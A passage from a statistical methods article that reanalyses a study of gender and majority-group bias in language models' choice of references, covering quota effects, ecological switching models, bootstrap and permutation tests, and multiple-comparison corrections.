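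A constant preference would produce a fall of this kind. Going from 10 to 30 picks in a list of 48 should reduce a small NSD by about a third (from 0.042 to 0.028, for example) if the model picks papers one by one, and by about half (from 0.042 to 0.020) if the picks are independent. The test is therefore not evidence that asking for more references makes a model more even-handed. A score that stayed level would suggest a stronger preference at each pick.

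List length has a similar effect. He reports that the gap between GPT-4o's ratios for men and women widened in longer lists, and takes this as a sign that more competition amplifies the bias. But the quota stayed at ten, so the longer lists were depleted less. In evenly split lists, an ω of 1.5 gives an expected NSD of 0.140 for 20 papers, 0.163 for 30 and 0.178 for 48. At least part of the widening could therefore come from reduced depletion, although He's averages over single references make it hard to say how much.

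These calculations treat papers in a group as equally attractive apart from their names. A referee raised the same point about the analysis of journals in *Modelling Preference Data with the Wallenius Distribution* (2017), the original study of the 174 statisticians. In response, the paper states that its weights are meant to rank categories, not single journals. The differences between papers matter more in He's task, because the model is prompted to choose by relevance.

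Unequal relevance can even reverse the effect of the quota. Suppose eight of the 48 references, four under each gender's names, are so relevant that the model always picks them, and ω is 1.5 for the other 40. With a quota of ten, names can affect only two places, and the NSD is about 0.04. With a quota of 30, they can affect 22 places, and the NSD rises to about 0.10. Real lists probably combine this effect with depletion, so a small change in the NSD could result from two larger changes that nearly cancel.

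Comparing ω across quotas is a better test than comparing NSDs, though it corrects only for depletion. It requires no new data if the two groups come from the same lists, because the NSD, the group sizes and the quota together determine both selection rates. The order of the picks could help to separate the effects of relevance. If a model returns 30 references with the most relevant first, an analyst can compare the selection rates for the first ten with the rates when the model was asked for only ten. If these match, the change in the score comes from the extra 20 picks, which the analyst can examine separately, using only the papers still available after the first ten.

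## Separating a preference for a group from a preference for the majority

A model that over-selects men's papers from a list of 15 men's papers and 5 women's may have a *group preference*, which favours men whatever their share of the list, or a *majority preference*, which favours whichever group is larger. Both lead the model to under-select women from a mostly male list of engineers, but only a majority preference leads it to under-select men from a mostly female list of nurses.

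If men are the majority in every list, the results can't separate a preference for men from a preference for whichever group is the majority. Suppose that over many such lists the model selects 53.3% of the men's papers and 40% of the women's, an NSD of 0.143. Either preference could account for the whole score. More lists of the same kind would only measure the NSD more precisely. Rotating the women's names through the papers doesn't help either, because men are still the majority in every list.

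### Reversing the list

The remedy is to repeat the test with 5 men's papers and 15 women's. A group preference keeps its direction when the majority changes, while a majority preference changes direction. Let b be the part of the score that comes from a preference for men, and c the part that comes from a preference for the majority. Then:

Men in the majority: NSD = b + c

Men in the minority: NSD = b − c

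The value b is half the sum of the two scores, and c is half their difference. All the models in the table below score 0.143 when men are in the majority.

| Model's preferences | b | c | NSD, 15 men and 5 women | NSD, 5 men and 15 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For men only | 0.143 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| For the majority only | 0 | 0.143 | 0.143 | −0.143 |
| For both equally | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0 |
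| For women, and more strongly for the majority | −0.050 | 0.193 | 0.143 | −0.243 |

If a model prefers men and prefers the majority group equally strongly, the two preferences cancel out on lists where women are the majority, and the model scores 0. An analyst who tested only those lists would conclude that the model ignores gender.

When nearly every real list in a field has a male majority, researchers have to make lists with a female majority by changing the names, as He did.

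### He's four comparisons

He's study used both versions of every unbalanced list. This gives four selection rates: one for men as the majority, one for men as the minority, and the same two for women. Pairing each of the men's rates with each of the women's gives four scores. The four models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two and are not from He's study.

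| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the majority, women in the minority | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Men in the minority, women in the majority | 0.020 | 0.011 | −0.021 | −0.030 |
| Each gender when in the minority | 0.042 | 0.019 | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Each gender when in the majority | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| Preference for men (b) | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
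| Preference for the majority (c) | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.023 |

He concludes that GPT-4o has both preferences, and that Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku favour only the majority. The values of b and c broadly agree with this, but GPT-4o's preference for men is more than four times as large as its preference for the majority. GPT-4o-mini shows only a preference for men. He suggests that the more advanced models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, tend to have stronger biases. This holds for the two OpenAI models, but Claude Haiku's values are slightly further from zero than Claude Sonnet's.

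All these preferences are small. GPT-4o's b means it selected men's papers at a rate about 5% higher than women's. Claude Sonnet's c means it selected the majority's papers at a rate about 4% higher than the minority's. If a model with this second preference chose ten papers from a list of 20, 5 of them from the minority, the minority would lose one place in about every 13 lists.

If He pooled lists of different lengths, c contains an error that reversing the lists doesn't remove. The error depends on which gender is the smaller group, as a majority preference does, so it cancels out of b but stays in c. However, all four models chose from the same lists, so the error would change c by about the same amount for each of them and can't explain why c is at least 0.015 higher for the Claude models than for the OpenAI models.

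### Results by field

He also reports the scores for six groups of disciplines. Each cell gives the score with men in the majority, then the score with men in the minority.

| Field (articles) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences (210) | 0.041 / 0.023 | 0.002 / −0.004 | 0.018 / −0.021 | 0.022 / −0.031 |
| Engineering (60) | 0.030 / 0.029 | 0.013 / −0.006 | 0.028 / −0.033 | 0.032 / −0.010 |
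| Medicine and health (60) | 0.038 / 0.025 | 0.030 / 0.023 | 0.041 / −0.013 | ≈ 0 / −0.050 |
| Agriculture (30) | 0.039 / 0.021 | 0.016 / 0.042 | −0.007 / −0.031 | 0.016 / −0.003 |
| Social sciences (180) | 0.021 / 0.007 | −0.005 / 0.000 | 0.007 / −0.005 | 0.011 / −0.041 |
| Humanities (120) | 0.018 / 0.016 | 0.012 / 0.011 | 0.034 / −0.022 | 0.016 / −0.043 |

Copying these figures from the PDF drops some of the minus signs, but two checks can recover them. First, the overall score is the unweighted average of the six field scores. Second, all four comparisons use the same four rates, so the two scores in each cell add up to nearly the same total as the scores from the other two comparisons for that field. The signs above satisfy both checks.

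The plain average gives the 30 agricultural articles as much weight as the 210 in the natural sciences. Weighting fields by number of articles cuts GPT-4o-mini's b from 0.011 to 0.005, because most of its preference for men comes from medicine and agriculture. The other models' values of b and c change by less than 0.003.

For both Claude models, c is positive in every field, ranging from 0.006 to 0.031, but b is much less consistent. Claude Sonnet's b is 0.014 in medicine and −0.019 in agriculture, so its overall value of zero averages positive and negative values, some of which may be noise. GPT-4o's b is positive in every field, ranging from 0.014 in the social sciences to 0.032 in the natural sciences.

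Some of He's statements about the fields are too broad. He writes that GPT-4o-mini favoured men in every field, but in the natural and social sciences all its scores were within 0.006 of zero and most were negative. He also writes that the social sciences had the least bias for all the models, which is true of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet but not of Claude Haiku. Claude Haiku's score there, −0.041, was one of its furthest from zero, and it was closest to parity in agriculture.

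The pattern is too irregular to support his suggestion that the models may be amplifying the gender balance of each discipline. He notes that women are well represented in the social sciences and that men have historically dominated agriculture. But Claude Haiku favoured men in engineering and women in medicine, while GPT-4o favoured men about equally in both.

### The mitigation prompt

He tried to remove both preferences by adding three notes to the instructions for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. The notes told the models to put relevance first, not to systematically prefer men's papers or the gender that dominates the list, and not to guess gender from names. The last two notes conflict, because a model can't tell which gender dominates a list without guessing gender from names.

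The notes reduced the normalised selection difference (NSD) only modestly, and not significantly. When women were in the majority, the notes strengthened the preference for the majority. He concludes that simple instructions may not be enough.

A small shift towards women's papers could produce the same mixed result. If the notes lowered Claude Sonnet's b by 0.005 and left c unchanged, its score would go from 0.020 to 0.015 in lists with a male majority and from −0.021 to −0.026 in lists with a female majority. The bias would shrink in the first case and grow in the second, even though the preference for the majority had not changed. This is plausible because the notes warn against preferring men's papers but not against preferring women's. Calculating b and c with and without the notes would show whether it happened.

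Removing the authors' names would be more straightforward, as He points out, but names are often important for choosing references and for studying citations.

### How the quota links the comparisons

The four comparisons provide only two separate pieces of evidence. With a fixed quota, how the genders compare as minorities determines how they compare as majorities.

Suppose each list has N papers, n of them from the minority, and the model always picks k. Let F_min and F_maj be the women's selection rates as the minority and the majority, and M_min and M_maj the men's. The selections in each version of the list must add up to the quota:

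Women in the minority: n × F_min + (N − n) × M_maj = k

Men in the minority: n × M_min + (N − n) × F_maj = k

Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

M_maj − F_maj = (M_min − F_min) × n/(N − n)

The gap between the two majority rates is the gap between the two minority rates multiplied by the ratio of the minority's size to the majority's. Suppose a model picks 10 papers from 20, of which 5 are by the minority gender. If it selects 40% of the women's papers when women are the minority and 60% of the men's when men are, it must select 8 of the 15 men's papers (53.3%) in the first case and 7 of the 15 women's (46.7%) in the second. The gap is 20 points between the minority rates and 6.7 points between the majority rates, a third as large because the minority is a third the size of the majority.

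For small scores, this leads to a simple rule. If p is the minority's share of the list, then:

NSD, each gender when in the minority ≈ 2b(1 − p)

NSD, each gender when in the majority ≈ 2bp

Both scores measure b multiplied by a factor that depends on the list, and neither depends on c, so an analyst can't use these two comparisons to measure a preference for the majority. GPT-4o's scores of 0.042 and 0.009 add up to 0.051, which is twice its b. Their ratio corresponds to a minority of about 18%, well within the range He used. The larger score makes GPT-4o's preference for men look about 1.6 times as strong as it is within a typical list.

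The rule also predicts how the scores change with the size of the minority if b stays at 0.026.

| Minority | NSD, each gender when in the minority | NSD, each gender when in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 48 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| 10 of 20 (evenly split) | 0.026 | 0.026 |

One score falls as the minority grows and the other rises, like the gaps between GPT-4o's selection rate ratios. An analyst can add the two scores to learn whether the preference itself changes with the size of the minority. Their sum is 2b, so it stays constant if the preference does.

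The link exists only because the quota is fixed. If a model could approve any number of papers, its selection rates in the two versions of the list could vary independently, and the comparisons would be separate evidence.

### The missing bias in evenly split lists

An evenly split list has no majority, so c drops out and the score should equal b. GPT-4o should therefore score about 0.026, which means picking an average of 5.13 papers by men and 4.87 by women from lists of 20 with a quota of ten. But He found no significant difference between the genders in evenly split lists.

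A lack of data is a possible but not obvious explanation. If GPT-4o had chosen from two such lists for each of the 660 articles, it would have selected about 340 more papers under men's names than under women's, roughly four times the standard deviation expected from chance. Depletion can't explain the result, because it lowers the scores of even and uneven lists by similar amounts.

The assumption of a constant b may be wrong instead. GPT-4o might favour men's names only when one gender is clearly outnumbered, whichever gender that is. If this adds an amount d to the score, the two unbalanced lists give b + d + c and b + d − c. Half their sum is then b + d, so the reversal can't separate b from d. If b were zero and d were 0.026, GPT-4o would produce the scores He reports for the unbalanced lists and show no bias in the balanced ones.

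It is hard to say why a model would behave like this, and a non-significant result doesn't show that the bias is zero. The scores for the balanced lists would help, but He's table of NSDs includes only the unbalanced ones. Until someone measures them, GPT-4o's b is best read as its average preference for men in unbalanced lists.

Claude Sonnet favoured the majority by almost the same amount whether it was men or women, so its score in evenly split lists should be close to zero.

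### Predators that favour common prey

Ecologists face the same problem when a predator eats a disproportionate amount of one kind of prey. It may prefer that prey, or it may concentrate on whatever is common, which ecologists call *switching* or *frequency-dependent selection*. In 1968 John Allen and Bryan Clarke tested which was happening by offering wild birds artificial prey in two colours at a ratio of nine to one, then reversing the ratio. All four species favoured whichever colour was more common.

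A more recent experiment, reported in *Predation, prey preference and switching behaviour of the soil predatory mite*, adds an even mixture. Each mite received 60 immature flies of two types, in a ratio of 20:40, 30:30 or 40:20. The test for switching is based on a rule that the ecologist William Murdoch proposed in 1969. Without switching, the ratio of the two types eaten equals the ratio offered multiplied by a constant. This constant is the rate ratio, so without switching the NSD is also the same in every mixture. A predator that switches eats more of a type than the rule predicts when that type is common, and less when it is rare.

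An analyst could estimate the constant from evenly split candidate lists and use it to predict selections from unbalanced ones. If the constant is 1, Claude Sonnet selects men more often than predicted when they are the majority and less often when they are the minority, which looks like switching. GPT-4o selects men more often than predicted in both cases, so its results do not look like switching.

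Greenwood and Elton's 1979 model measures both kinds of preference at once. Harvey and White (1990), in *Prey selection by larvae of Pyrrhosoma nymphula*, give the formula, which is written here with β for the exponent because b already has another meaning:

e₁/e₂ = (V × A₁/A₂)^β

Here e₁ and e₂ are the numbers of each type eaten, and A₁ and A₂ are the numbers available. V measures the preference that doesn't depend on abundance, and equals 1 when there is no such preference. The exponent β measures the effect of abundance, and is 1 when there is no effect, above 1 when the predator favours the common type and below 1 when it favours the rare type.

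The split into b and c is a special case of this model. Dividing both sides by A₁/A₂ turns the left side into the rate ratio, and for small scores half its natural logarithm is close to the NSD. With men's papers as type 1, this gives:

NSD ≈ ½β ln V + ½(β − 1) ln(A₁/A₂)

Swapping the two groups' shares of the list changes the sign of ln(A₁/A₂) but not the first term. The first term is therefore b, and the second is c when men are the majority and −c when they are the minority. If He's typical list had three majority papers for every minority paper, Claude Sonnet's c of 0.021 would correspond to a β of about 1.04.

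Most feeding experiments would not detect an effect this small. Harvey and White offered damselfly larvae small and large mosquito larvae in ratios of 1:3, 1:1 and 3:1, with ten trials of each ratio at each of three densities. Their estimates of β were 0.80, 1.02 and 0.71, but the 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.4 on either side. All the intervals for β and V included 1, so the experiment found no evidence of either kind of preference. Researchers can give a language model thousands of lists to choose from, so they can detect much smaller effects.

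The model also shows why a single value of c is incomplete. If β is constant, c should grow as the list becomes more unequal. A theory by van Leeuwen, Brännström and colleagues (2013), in *A generalized functional response for predators that switch between multiple prey species*, predicts that this growth levels off. They assume that a predator tends to attack the same type of prey that it ate last. When two types are equally attractive apart from this habit, the rate ratio is:

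(A₁ + sA₂)/(sA₁ + A₂)

s measures how readily the predator moves from one type to the other, and an s of 1 means that its last meal has no influence on its next. For papers, an s of 0.92 means that a model is 8% less likely to pick a given woman's paper just after picking a man's than just after picking a woman's. This small effect is enough to produce Claude Sonnet's c at a ratio of three to one. The table compares the two theories, ignoring depletion.

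| Majority to minority | c if β is 1.04 | c if s is 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3:2 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 3:1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 23:1 | 0.059 | 0.038 |

The theories make noticeably different predictions only for very unequal lists. Van Leeuwen and colleagues note that most feeding experiments don't cover a wide enough range of ratios to distinguish them. Lists of 48 with a minority of two would, since swapping the majority and minority extends the range from 1:23 to 23:1. The order of a model's picks could also be tested. If each pick influences the next, papers of the same gender should follow one another more often than expected from their relevance and numbers.

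Van Leeuwen and colleagues predict weaker switching when there are more than two types of prey. In their simulations, the exponent never reached 1.55 with ten species, but could approach 2 with two. A model's preference for the majority might similarly be harder to detect in lists whose names vary by both gender and ethnicity. They also note that some formulas for switching give absurd results when one prey type is split into two groups that differ only in size, because the formulas predict a preference for the larger group. An analyst who divides women's papers into smaller groups could have the same problem.

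Even a clear effect of abundance doesn't show what causes it. *Does frequency-dependent predation really depend on frequency of prey?* (Uchida and Ito, 1998) reviews experiments in which pigeons' choices also depended on how conspicuous and how rewarding the prey was. Uchida and Ito note that Greenwood and Elton's formula closely resembles the *generalised matching law*, which psychologists use to relate how often an animal chooses an option to how often that option is rewarded.

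### Newer models

He's results are a poor guide to current models, whose gender biases vary widely. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) asked models how far they agreed with using violence against a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average agreement with abuse was 7.00 for a male victim and 1.48 for a female victim, but its agreement with torture was 7.00 for both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 showed significant gender gaps for both abuse and torture, though Claude Fable 5's were fairly small. These are moral judgements rather than selections from a list, so they don't provide new values of b or c.

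Some newer experiments ask models to choose between two candidates. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (January 2026) found an extremely small deviation from parity between ethnic groups in the pooled choices, which disappeared when the researcher removed the field stating each candidate's ethnicity. The lean towards women in Rozado's test with pairs of CVs was more than five times the size of GPT-4o's b for references, and in the opposite direction.

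A pair with one candidate from each group has no majority, so these experiments can measure only b. A model with a strong preference for the majority could score 0 on every pair and still under-select women from a mostly male list of engineers.

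## Uncertainty and statistical tests

In He's study, GPT-4o favours men with an NSD of 0.026, and Claude Sonnet favours the majority with an NSD of 0.021. Scores this small are evidence of a preference only if they are larger than chance alone would be likely to produce.

### Chance in a single list

Suppose a model picks 10 papers at random from a list of 5 women's papers and 15 men's. The number of women's papers it picks follows the *hypergeometric distribution*, which describes draws without replacement. The probability of picking x women's papers is the number of ways to choose x from 5 and 10 − x from 15, divided by the 184,756 ways to choose 10 papers from 20. The probability is 34.8% each for two and three women's papers, 13.5% each for one and four, and 1.6% each for none and five.

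If N is the length of the list, k is the quota and p is the women's share of the list, then:

Variance of women's selections = k × p(1 − p) × (N − k)/(N − 1)

Here the number of women's papers selected has a variance of 0.987 and a standard deviation of 0.99. Selecting one more women's paper raises the women's SRR by 0.4 and lowers the men's by 0.13, so the two ratios have standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.13. Both ratios come from the same count, so the smaller standard deviation doesn't make the men's ratio a more precise measurement.

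Near parity, the NSD's standard deviation is about 0.265 for one list. Pooling L independent lists divides it by the square root of L:

Standard error of NSD ≈ √[(N − k)/(4k × p(1 − p) × (N − 1) × L)]

With 100 lists the standard error is 0.026, the same size as GPT-4o's preference for men.

A single list can rarely provide evidence of bias. If none of the model's five picks are women's papers, the two-sided p-value is 0.033, meaning that random picks would give a result at least this extreme, in either direction, 3.3% of the time. The p-value is the same if all five are women's papers. Any other result is well within what chance would produce.

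### The textbook standard error

Krebs, in *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences*, gives a standard error for the selection ratio when availability is known exactly:

Standard error = √[o(1 − o)/(U × p²)]

Here o is the group's share of the selections, U is the total number of selections, and p is the group's availability. For the moose in the interior of the burn, whose ratio was 0.63, the formula gives 0.11.

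For the women's papers at parity, the formula gives 0.55 instead of 0.40. It treats every selection as an independent draw, but the model fills a fixed number of places and can't pick the same paper twice. Multiplying by √[(N − k)/(N − 1)] corrects this. The correction is smaller for longer lists. With ten picks from 48, the uncorrected figure is only 11% too high.

Krebs also gives a test for the difference between two selection ratios, but the printed formula has a sign error. When one group's share of the selections rises by chance, the other's tends to fall, which makes the difference between them more variable. The formula subtracts the term for this effect instead of adding it. In the moose example, correcting the sign lowers the test statistic from 12.7 to 9.5, which is still significant. But for two equally common groups, the printed formula gives a variance of zero, so any difference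 would appear certain.

The textbook formula also ignores dependence between lists, so its standard error can be too large or too small. In the earlier example, the model picks the same ten papers every time, so its pooled NSD is always exactly 0. Treating the four rotated lists as independent would still give a standard error of 0.17 for the pooled NSD.

Repeated answers to the same list can make standard errors too small if they are treated as independent. In *Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026), three models each picked six software developers from each of 100 groups of ten, and did this ten times per group. The statistical analysis assumed that observations were independent because each profile belonged to a different developer, but each profile appeared in ten runs. If a model gave the same answer every time, the ten runs would contain no more information than one,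 and the standard errors would be too small by a factor of about three.

Lists made from the same source article share its topic and references, and names may matter more for some articles than for others, so results from these lists may be correlated. Language model tests often contain groups of related items like this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which allow results within a group to be correlated. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

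In He's design the natural cluster is the source article. If all articles have the same number of lists, the analyst pools the lists within each article, subtracts the women's selection rate from the men's, and finds the standard deviation of these differences across articles. Dividing that standard deviation by the square root of the number of articles, and then by the sum of the two overall selection rates, gives the standard error of the NSD when the NSD is small.

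### Resampling the source articles

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Krebs recommends this kind of method for preference indices because their formulas make standard errors hard to derive. For He's design, the steps would be:

1. Keep all the lists made from one source article together, with the model's answers.
2. Draw 660 articles at random from the 660 in the study, putting each one back after drawing it. Some articles will appear more than once, and about 37% will not appear at all.
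3. Add up the selections and exposures for the drawn articles, counting an article twice if it was drawn twice, and calculate the NSD.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, and the range that contains the middle 95% of them as a confidence interval.

Resampling individual papers or lists would break up the rotation and lose the links between lists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases for the same reason. When comparing two models, or one model with and without a mitigation prompt, the analyst should use the same resampled articles for both and record the difference in each resample. This removes variation that the two sets of results share.

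The interval covers only the variation that the resampling reproduces. Resampling articles shows how the score might change with other articles, but not with other names or another wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that, for models used as judges, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small. Collecting more data made the intervals less likely to contain the true value, because they narrowed around the result for one set-up.

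The analyst must also decide whether to pool the counts or average over articles. Krebs gives the example of two foxes, one that ate one hare and one that ate 99 mice. Pooling the prey gives a diet of 1% hares, while averaging the two foxes' diets gives 50%. Krebs prefers 50% because the foxes, not the prey, are the independent observations. Similarly, if one article has 24 lists and another has two, pooling gives the first article twelve times the weight of the second.

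Calculating a separate NSD for each article and averaging them would give the articles equal weight but introduce another error. As the section on quotas explained, the NSDs of single lists of 20 average about 0.037 even when a model has no preference. If each article has four lists, this error falls to about 0.009, which is still a third of GPT-4o's preference for men. A better method is to average each group's selection rate over the articles and then calculate the NSD once. Because this method takes the ratio after averaging, the error almost disappears when there are many articles.

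### Swapping the group labels

A *permutation test* measures how often a score as large as the observed one would occur if the labels had no effect. The design used by He suits this test well because every unbalanced list is paired with another that has the same papers in the same order but with the genders swapped. If a model ignores gender, each answer is equally likely to have come from either list.

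Suppose papers 1–5 have women's names in the first list and men's names in the mirror image. The model picks two of them in the first list and three in the second. It has then selected 9 papers under women's names and 11 under men's, from 20 exposures each, so the NSD is 0.10. Exchanging the genders in both lists turns this into −0.10. The test works as follows:

1. Pair each list with its mirror image and calculate the NSD for all the pairs together.
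2. Toss a coin for each pair, and exchange the genders in both lists if it lands heads.
3. Calculate the NSD again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps about 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of results at least as far from zero as the real score.

Suppose eight pairs have equally large differences, all favouring men. If a coin flip decided the direction of each difference, there would be 256 equally likely outcomes, and only two would put all the differences on the same side. The p-value is therefore 2/256, or 0.008. If seven pairs favour men and one favours women, it rises to 0.07.

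The test needs no formula for competition between picks or for differences in relevance, because it keeps every answer intact. A preference for the majority doesn't invalidate it either, since exchanging the genders leaves the same papers in the majority. To test for a majority preference, the analyst can count the minority's selections and shuffle the answers among all eight lists of a rotation and its mirror image. If the model ignored names, its answers would not differ systematically among these lists.

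Using a separate coin flip to decide whether to exchange each pair tests whether gender affected the answers at all. To test whether the average effect across articles is zero, when some articles may favour men and others women, one coin flip should decide for all of an article's pairs.

Without matched lists, an analyst can shuffle the demographic labels within each list. For a single list, this reproduces the hypergeometric distribution. If the lists use real authors' names, however, a significant result may reflect only differences in relevance between the groups.

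### The conditional logit model

A *conditional logit model* compares the items a language model selected with those it didn't select from the same list. It can estimate the effect of gender while controlling for other features, such as an item's position or length. Each item's score, x·β, is the sum of its features (x), each multiplied by its coefficient (β). A positive coefficient means the feature makes selection more likely.

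The likelihood for one list, in the form Pagan and colleagues use, is:

L(β) = exp(Σ x·β over the selected items) / Σ exp(Σ x·β over the items in S)

The outer sum in the denominator runs over every set S of k items from the list. A set's weight is the exponential of the sum of its items' scores. A list's likelihood is the weight of the set the model picked divided by the total weight of all the sets it could have picked. The analyst chooses the coefficients that maximise the product of the likelihoods across all lists.

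Software can calculate the total weight of all the ways to pick 10 posts from 100 in about a thousand short steps, without listing all 17 trillion or so. It adds the posts one at a time. Each set of ten either includes the newest post or doesn't, so the software can work out the new total from two totals it has already calculated for the earlier posts.

If gender is the only feature, the exponential of its coefficient is an odds ratio, and the model is equivalent to Fisher's version of the biased urn. For the answer with eight papers by men and two by women, the estimated odds ratio is 1.67, with a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 12, so this one list is compatible with a strong preference in either direction.

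Comparing only items from the same list accounts for unequal pools. Anything shared by every item in a list, such as the source article or the wording of the prompt, adds the same amount to the score of every possible set and cancels out. The quota and the group sizes determine which sets are possible, so the calculation already includes them. A list with only men's papers contributes nothing to the gender coefficient.

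Ordinary logistic regression treats each item as a separate yes-or-no decision regardless of its list, so it repeats the pooling error from the earlier example of the engineers and nurses. Clustered standard errors don't solve this because they change only the estimated uncertainty, not the coefficient.

An analyst who has reversed lists can separate a group preference from a majority preference by including one feature for men's names and another for belonging to the larger group.

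The model corrects only for features the analyst has measured. Its usual standard errors treat the lists as independent, so when the same papers appear in several lists, the analyst should still cluster by source article or use the bootstrap.

### Zero counts and small groups

If a model never selects anyone from a group, the conditional logit estimate for that group has no finite value. *Once Upon a Team* shows this problem in ordinary logistic regression. For developers who listed their pronouns as she/her/they/them, the odds ratio was about 25 million for GPT-4o-mini and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and both confidence intervals ran from zero to infinity. Such estimates usually occur when a model selects every member of a small group or none of them, although Parziale and colleagues report that they found no such cases.

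The bootstrap also fails when no article has a selection from the group, but less visibly. No resample can have a selection from the group either, so every resample gives the same NSD, either +1 or −1, and the interval has no width. An upper limit on the group's selection rate is more useful. With no selections from n independent exposures, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so a group with 60 exposures could still have a selection rate of up to about 5%.

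Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, propose adding counts based on another group's results to stabilise the scores of small groups. This avoids zeros, but it also brings the two groups' rates closer together, so it tends to understate the gap between them.

With many groups, overestimating the gap is the more common error. Suppose a list of 20 contains two papers from each of ten ethnic groups, and a model picks ten papers at random from each of 50 such lists. Every group has 100 exposures and a true selection rate of 50%. The highest and lowest observed rates will still differ by chance, by about 16 percentage points on average, an NSD of about 0.16.

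Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary of group differences they examined, including the gap and the ratio between the highest and lowest groups. For the variance of the groups' rates, they derive its exact size:

Expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The squared standard errors are largest for small groups, so dividing the same data into more groups makes a model look less fair. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a similar distortion in standard measures of calibration error, which compare predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. These measures give higher values for smaller groups even when the predictions are equally good.

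Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects the estimated variance between groups for noise, but an ordinary bootstrap inflates it again because each resample adds a second round of noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with no real differences between them. None of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero, even when they applied the correction to each resample. Subtracting roughly twice as much, to allow for both rounds of noise, raised the share of intervals containing zero to over 99%. In a real data set on incomes, the same change removed apparently clear evidence that a model's accuracy in identifying high earners differed by race and age.

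A permutation test avoids the problem if the analyst records the largest gap between any two groups after each shuffle. The analyst then compares the observed gap with the 16 points expected by chance, not with zero.

### Many comparisons at once

There are 96 NSDs in He's results by field, one for each combination of four models, four comparisons and six fields. If no model had any preference, about five would still be significant at the 5% level. Some NSDs are based on only 30 articles, which makes large scores more likely to occur by chance.

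A *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Krebs uses it for the confidence intervals of the moose's four habitats. *Holm's method* is less strict but limits the chance of even one false positive to the same 5%. The analyst compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

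The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* instead limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank multiplied by 0.05/m. The result with that p-value and all results ranked before it count as significant.

The table applies the three methods to illustrative p-values for six fields.

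| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| 0.009 | No | Significant | Significant |
| 0.012 | No | Significant | Significant |
| 0.020 | No | No | Significant |
| 0.040 | No | No | Significant |
| 0.300 | No | No | No |

The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's or the Benjamini–Hochberg method to all pairs of models.

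He marks significant differences with stars but doesn't name the test or mention a correction. The error bars show standard errors "across experimental replicates", but he doesn't specify whether a replicate is a paper, a list or an article. If it is a paper, the standard errors don't account for the competition for places or the links between lists.

The stars also can't show whether GPT-4o is more biased than the other models. One model's score can be significant and another's not even when the difference between them is well within chance. The models chose from the same lists, so a direct test could compare them article by article. Miller gives the standard error of such a paired difference:

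√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

If both scores have a standard error of 0.010 and their results have a correlation of 0.5 across articles, the standard error of the difference is 0.010. Ignoring the pairing would give 0.014.

### Temperature 0

At temperature 0, the setting He used, a model always chooses the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) instead of drawing one at random. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how much variation this removes when models grade the same essay repeatedly. Across 11 models, the random draws accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats.

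Some variation can remain because of how companies run their models. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server often processes one user's request in a batch with other people's. The batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

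Software changes can also alter a model's output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the component that computes attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, and the text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts. Different wording does not necessarily mean that the model picks different papers, so researchers should check whether the selections also change.

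Temperature 0 doesn't remove the variation between articles, names or prompts, and repeating a list at this setting adds little information.

Setting the temperature to 0 can make results more variable from one item to the next. Miller considers true-or-false questions where a model's probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, probabilities above one half become 1 and those below become 0, which triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Similarly, suppose a model would select a paper 55% of the time under a man's name and 45% under a woman's. At temperature 0, it might always select the paper under the man's name and never under the woman's. If the probabilities were 70% and 60%, it might select the paper every time under both names, and the preference would disappear.

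Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and suggests averaging several answers to each question. Averaging helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the variation between questions. For candidate lists, new articles are usually more informative than further repeats.

### How many lists are enough

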